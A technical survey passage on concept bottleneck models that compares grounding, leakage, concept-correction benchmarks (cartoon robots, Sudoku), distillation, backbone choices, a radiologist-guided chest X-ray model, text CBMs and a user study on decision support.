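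| Dataset | Hits, best other CBM | Hits, evidence-aligned | Hits, without region objectives | Label accuracy with / without region objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 56.2% | 98.4% | 17.8% | 85.9% / 86.2% |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5% | 89.7% | 35.6% | 96.5% / 96.7% |
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0% | 83.2% | 39.9% | 88.3% / 88.6% |
| CelebA | 91.3% | 99.9% | 64.8% | 41.2% / 40.9% |

The region objectives had almost no effect on label accuracy. Their main drawback is the annotation they require, though the model needs it only during training. When only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions, the model still had more hits than any other CBM on all six datasets with annotated regions, and its label accuracy stayed within 1.6 points of the fully annotated version's.

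The hit rate somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the window covers about a sixth of the image and training directly shapes the maps that the test examines. Removing parts of the image is a more independent check. Depending on the dataset, removing the right region lowered a concept's score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations on average, while removing another region lowered it by at most 0.21. The scores therefore respond to the right region, but only weakly on some datasets.

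These tests measure grounding, not leakage. The class loss also trains the concept layer, as it does in joint models, which Saralajew and colleagues found to gain information about species but lose information about their concepts. On CUB, the evidence-aligned model identified 86% of the birds, but its mean average precision for the concepts was only 32%. This metric measures how well the scores rank images that show a concept above those that don't. Noisy concept labels may explain part of the difference, but a score can also come from the right part of the bird and still carry more information about the species than the named concept does.

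## How do the results depend on the task, the data and the backbone?

A concept bottleneck suits a task when properties that people can name determine the label, the concept set covers those properties, and the readout can detect them. Severity grading on knee X-rays nearly meets these conditions, because radiologists assign the grade from the findings used as concepts.

Other tasks don't meet the first condition. In *PriCBMs*, Pei, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a CBM that warns users about private information in photographs they are about to share. A photographed letter might expose a name, an address or an illness, so recognising the letter isn't enough to determine the label. They had GPT-4o write concepts for each privacy risk, but the class "safe" was hard to describe because safe photographs contain much the same things as risky ones. Their model therefore labels a photograph "safe"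 only when it finds no risk.

### The ceiling set by an incomplete concept set

If two classes share all their concept values, a head that receives only those values can do no better than pick the more common class. The highest possible accuracy is

ceiling = Σ_c P(c) · max_y P(y | c)

where the sum runs over all combinations c of true concept values. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cardinals, robins, American crows and fish crows, and the concepts are "red breast" and "crest". Cardinals have both, robins have only the red breast, and the crows have neither. The ceiling is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Twenty more concepts on which the crows agree would leave it at 75%. Birders tell these two crows apart mainly by their calls, so a concept that separates them might not be visible in a photograph at all.

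When every class is equally common and has one fixed set of concept values, the highest accuracy possible from true concepts is the number of distinct sets divided by the number of classes. PartImageNet has 158 classes, and true concepts support 12% accuracy on it, which matches what about 19 distinct sets would give.

### Robots: a benchmark for decision support

On real data, it is hard to tell whether a CBM failed because of its design or its concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found that 72 of 123 papers on concept-based models used CUB, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete. They built two synthetic benchmarks in which the rule linking concepts to labels is known.

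The first task is to classify cartoon robots as "Glorps" or "Drents". Nine body parts define each robot, and the feet come in ten subtypes, five pointy and five flat. A robot gets 6 points for each of five features, such as a round head, and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. Robots with more than 16.5 points are nearly always Glorps. Researchers can change the rule, the image resolution, the choice of concepts and the quality of the labels, and can generate text or tables instead of images. The reported experiments use 32 × 32 pixel images.

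The training images contain only six of the ten foot subtypes, while the test images contain all ten. One concept set uses the properties in the rule, except elbows. A second, "discovered" set replaces "pointy feet" with the six subtypes seen in training, as an annotator with limited data might. The other sets shown here either use CLIP to label the discovered concepts or use concepts written by a language model.

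The table gives accuracy before and after a user supplies the true values of all concepts for the robots whose predictions seem most likely to change. ProbCBM is the probabilistic CBM, and ECBM is an energy-based model that predicts the label from the image until someone corrects a concept. A standard network reached 88% accuracy.

| Concepts | CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the rule | 84.5% / 92.0% | 84.2% / 89.2% | 86.8% / 90.2% | 87.3% / 91.0% |
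| Discovered | 77.6% / 85.7% | 85.8% / 87.6% | 86.1% / 86.1% | 74.0% / 84.3% |
| Discovered, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% / 53.6% | 84.8% / 84.8% | 82.1% / 73.8% | 83.8% / 72.9% |
| Written by a language model | 72.7% / 64.1% | 85.3% / 85.2% | 83.0% / 68.7% | 84.5% / 70.5% |

With discovered concepts, the ordinary CBM's remaining errors come from the data. All six foot concepts are false for a robot with an unfamiliar foot subtype, so correcting them cannot reveal whether its feet are pointy. Applying the ceiling formula to the published rule gives a maximum accuracy of about 77% for these robots and 93% for the rest, for which only the elbow information is missing. With every concept corrected, the CBM reached 77% and 92%, so a better head could have added almost nothing.

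The other three architectures can pass on information beyond the named concepts, but each failed to make up for the missing concept for a different reason. The CEM's embeddings contained the shape of unfamiliar feet, since a classifier trained on those robots recovered it 99% of the time, but the CEM's head had been trained on familiar feet and made little use of this information. In ProbCBM, a correction replaces a concept's image-based vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept the readout can't recognise, such as knees in these small images, the two learned vectors are nearly identical, so the correction removes image information and adds little. ECBM was eight points more accurate when trained without the concept losses, so learning incomplete concepts had damaged its image features.

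When concepts or labels were generated automatically, replacing a model's concept scores with the true values generally made its predictions worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the scores with each model's own yes-or-no answers, which changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the models depended on leakage that any replacement destroys. However, the ordinary CBM in these rows is an LF-CBM, whose real-valued scores may also record how clearly a concept is visible, so some of the lost information could be legitimate.

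The same pattern appeared on photographs of skin lesions. Correcting all of the clinicians' concepts raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. An LF-CBM's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after two corrections and was 68.8% after all of them. On 25 CUB species, with attribute labels for individual photographs, correcting all the concepts raised the CBM's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the LF-CBM's from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CUB figures come from a single training run.

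The benefit of correcting concepts also depends on who corrects them. A simulated expert and a multimodal language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The expert's answers gave the CBM 42% of the improvement available from perfect answers, compared with 11% for the language model's. The language model performed at chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the two exchanged only their answers about knees, their results swapped.

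Constraining the head can similarly reduce the gain from correcting concepts. When the team required the weight for knees to be nonnegative, training set it to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because the model no longer used a concept it couldn't detect, but the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about eight points to one or two.

### Sudoku: a benchmark for automation

The second benchmark asks a model to check 1,000 completed Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, half of them valid. The 27 concepts state whether each row, column and block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model may pass uncertain boards to a person, who can check selected concepts instead of the whole board. The measure is

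work saved = share of boards the model labels − average share of concepts a person checks

Each model must be 99% accurate on the boards it labels, with its confidence threshold set on separate validation boards. The table shows the work saved with no checks, with up to three concepts checked per uncertain board, and with unlimited checks.

| Model | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
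| CBM | 79.8% / 81.9% / 74.5% | 58.8% / 66.6% / 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% / 80.5% / 86.1% | 36.4% / 41.6% / 53.4% |
| ProbCBM | 79.5% / 80.3% / 80.5% | 39.6% / 40.5% / 26.5% |
| ECBM | 53.1% / 67.1% / 58.0% | 34.5% / 54.0% / 43.4% |
| Standard network | 2.6% | 4.3% |

Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the CBMs did so much better than the standard network because they learn the constraints separately from the rule that combines them. The CBM's readout also pools digits by row, column and block, so part of the solution is built into its design, while the standard network had to learn these groups from 600 training boards.

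The loss at low resolution comes from the data. The CBM's concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. If errors were independent, those shares would have been higher, at about 50% and 88%. Errors cluster because one misread digit can affect the concepts for its row, column and block.

Other boards stayed unresolved because of the head. At the higher resolution, 42% of the boards that the CBM left undecided would have stayed uncertain even if every concept had been corrected. Its head gave boards with two broken constraints an average 0.89 probability of being valid, although one broken constraint is enough to make a board invalid. When the rule is known, a designer can use it as the head. In a test with up to 30% of the training labels flipped, a CBM with the rule built in was unaffected, while a CBM with a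 learned head lost about five points of accuracy and the standard network lost about 20.

### Distillation on objects and scenes

Synthetic tasks isolate causes, but they don't show how much accuracy a bottleneck costs on ordinary photographs. Tapli and colleagues compared object and scene recognition in a framework they call CBM-Suite. It uses their nonlinear readout and trains the head by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. The teacher is a linear probe on the same backbone. The loss is

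L = α [L_class + λ‖W‖₁ + (1 − λ)‖W‖₂²] + β T² Σ_r p_r log(p_r / q_r)

Here p_r and q_r are the probabilities that the teacher and the CBM give to class r, after dividing each model's class totals by a temperature T. Suppose the teacher's totals for a photograph are 6 for cardinal, 4 for summer tanager and 0 for scarlet tanager. With T = 2, the probabilities are 71%, 26% and 4%. The true label gives only the class, cardinal, while these targets also indicate that the bird looks more like a summer tanager than a scarlet tanager.

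| Dataset | Without distillation | With distillation | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 (objects) | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Distillation closed about a third of the gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. Scenes may be harder to describe with concepts because different scenes share many objects. A bedroom and a hotel room both have a bed, a lamp and curtains, and differ partly in arrangement and purpose. Places365 also has more classes, and its teacher misclassified more than half the images, so the teacher's probabilities were less reliable. A badly chosen concept list is a less likely cause, since the scene concepts scored better than the object concepts on Tapli and colleagues' entropy measure (3.08 compared with 3.66, where lower is better).

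Concept bottleneck models don't always lose more accuracy on scenes than on objects. LF-CBM lost about four points on ImageNet and five on Places365 relative to a standard network. DCBM, which builds concepts from image regions, lost six points on ImageNet and three on Places365 relative to a linear probe. The large loss in CBM-Suite therefore probably depends on its readout and training as well as on the task.

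Distillation here trains only the head, so it can't add leakage to the concept scores, but it can train the head to use leakage already there. When Tapli and colleagues removed the nonlinear step, distillation brought accuracy on ImageNet100 to 90.37%, close to the probe's, as expected of a linear CBM with thousands of concepts. They say distilled models still need testing for leakage. Stammer and colleagues, who also train a CBM to match a teacher, add that if the teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, the CBM may reproduce it under plausible concept names.

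### Backbones and image-text models

CBM-Suite also varies two components that many papers keep fixed, the backbone and the image-text model that supplies the target concept scores. These are the accuracies on ImageNet100:

| Image-text model | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 | Franca | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 91.3% | 92.7% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| CLIP | 89.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
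| SigLIP | 90.1% | 91.7% | 93.7% | 96.1% |
| FLAIR | 87.0% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| SAIL | 85.6% | 89.3% | 88.4% | 93.6% |

Accuracy depended more on the backbone than on the image-text model. Averaged over the four image-text models, accuracy rose from 88.0% with ResNet-50 to 94.8% with Perception Encoder. Averaged over the backbones, it ranged from 89.2% with SAIL to 92.9% with SigLIP.

The order is reversed for the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. The average gap between the CBM and its own linear probe was less than one point with CLIP or SigLIP, 3.5 points with FLAIR and 4.5 with SAIL, and it varied less between backbones. A small gap doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. With CLIP, but not with SAIL, relevant concepts and Roman law terms had almost the same entropy on ImageNet100 (4.479 and 4.480).

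Because backbones differ this much, CBM-Suite's comparison with older CBMs is weak evidence about which method is better. CBM-Suite reports 92.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 65.1% for LF-CBM. But LF-CBM's backbone reached 70.1% without a bottleneck, so most of the 27-point lead comes from replacing the backbone with Perception Encoder. On ImageNet, LaBo's reported 84.0% is higher than CBM-Suite's 81.6%.

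The fine-grained result, 86.7% on CUB, is harder to interpret because the backbone is listed as ResNet-18 in the main text but as Perception Encoder in the supplement. Other teams report 76.7% for a ResNet-18 trained on CUB, which makes Perception Encoder more plausible.

### Chest X-rays with a radiologist's concepts

In medicine, an expert can define both the concepts and their links to the diagnosis. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) used 40,083 X-rays with written reports, 11 concepts such as "enlarged heart", and six labels such as pneumonia. A radiologist marked each concept as strongly linked, weakly linked or not linked to each label.

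An ordinary head computes the diagnosis from the findings. This model first describes how diseases produce findings, and then reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. The probability of finding k, given the diseases present, is

P(c_k = 1 | y) = 1 − (1 − λ_k) Π_{j present} (1 − η_jk)

where η_jk is the strength with which disease j produces the finding, and λ_k covers other causes. For example, let "opacities" have λ = 0.05, with strengths of 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for cardiac failure. The probability of opacities is 0.05 with neither disease, 0.62 with pneumonia alone and 0.73 with both. The model compares every combination of labels and finds which ones best explain the predicted findings. Unlinked pairs keep a strength of zero throughout training.

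| Model | Area under the ROC curve for diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Links limited by the radiologist | 0.797 |
| Same model, all links learned | 0.763 |
| Decision tree on the concepts | 0.736 |
| Standard network | 0.683 |

The radiologist's limits improved both accuracy and plausibility. Without them, the model learned to associate a collapsed lung with an "unremarkable" X-ray. The shared readout's area under the curve averaged 0.801 across the concepts, ranging from 0.725 for "consolidation" to 0.907 for "unremarkable". "Irregular hilum or mediastinum" had an area of 0.730 despite 90% accuracy. Accuracy can be high for a rare finding because always answering "absent" is usually right.

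The 11-point lead over a standard network is unusual for a CBM, and the labels may partly explain it. Rafferty and colleagues used lists of phrases to extract both concepts and diagnoses from the same reports, so the two may agree more closely than independent judgements of the X-rays would. One radiologist defined all the concepts and links, and the team has not yet tested the explanations with radiologists.

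### Text and language models

Text has the advantage that many concepts appear directly in the words. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adapts LF-CBM's approach to text. ChatGPT generates concepts for each class. A sentence-embedding model turns each text and concept into a vector, and the dot product of the two vectors is the text's score for that concept. A concept layer on a language model such as RoBERTa learns to reproduce these scores, and a sparse linear head predicts the class.

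Before the concept layer is trained, the scores are "corrected" using the class labels. A score is kept if it is positive and the concept was written for the text's own class, and is otherwise set to zero.

| Model | SST2 (film reviews) | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, uncorrected scores | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, corrected scores | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
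| Concepts labelled by a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction closed nearly all of the gap to the standard model, but it also puts class information into the concept labels, as VLG-CBM's detector prompts do. For example, one negative restaurant review praised the lobster and complained about the price. If ChatGPT had written the concept "amazing flavors" for the positive class, a training review like this one would score zero on it despite its praise for the food. Some of the gain of about 3.5 points may therefore be leakage.

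Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the texts that most activated a concept matched its name. Their model averaged 4.12, and the version with language-model labels averaged 2.75. That version had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, because yes-or-no labels for all of DBpedia would have taken 267 million queries. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports 3.92 for the model and 3.08 for a random baseline, so a rating near 3 is poor.

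In another test, the team deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp model, and its predictions for 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as calling the restaurant overpriced. The score seems to have responded to something else in the other 21%.

Another version of the model generates text. A few concepts can't determine every next word, so this version adds unnamed units beside the concept layer, through which most of the content can bypass the concepts. An additional training loss removes concept information from these units. Activating a news topic such as "sport" produced text on that topic 85% of the time with this loss and 52% without it.

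### When concepts help the person using the model

A CBM can fail to help its users even on a task that suits it. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* with 705 people, who judged whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Both CBMs used six concepts, and 80% of the predictions shown were correct.

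On the emails, people were right 76% of the time alone, 81% when they saw the model's label, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, whether or not they could change them. The three kinds of help (the label alone, with fixed concepts, or with editable concepts) did not differ significantly overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its label. Across both studies, Bogani and colleagues found that CBMs helped only when people considered the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actively changed them. Email concepts such as "time pressure" are harder to check than a striped chest because they are partly a matter of opinion.

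### Readouts tested outside images

Researchers have tested three kinds of readout on text:

- **Supervised predictors.** Bogani and colleagues trained one classifier per concept on the emails. *ShifaMind* (2026) uses a supervised readout to assign diagnosis codes to clinical text.
- **Similarity scores.** Sun and colleagues' sentence embeddings do for text what CLIP does for images.
- **Questions to a language model.** Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues scored adjectives for hate speech this way. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that software in which a language model answers fixed questions, and a rule turns the answers into an action, is also a CBM.

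Fewer models combine different types of input. f-CBM scores news photographs together with their text, and *Graph-Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (Lin, Zhang and Lu, 2025) lets a written hint set a concept's score to 1.

Object detectors and image regions have no direct equivalent in text. SpLiCE's sparse decomposition could in principle work with sentence vectors, and SAEs can learn from any feature vectors. But the published tests of SpLiCE, DN-CBM and Mechanistic CBM used images, so it is unknown whether these methods would be as accurate on documents or patient records with a few concepts per prediction.
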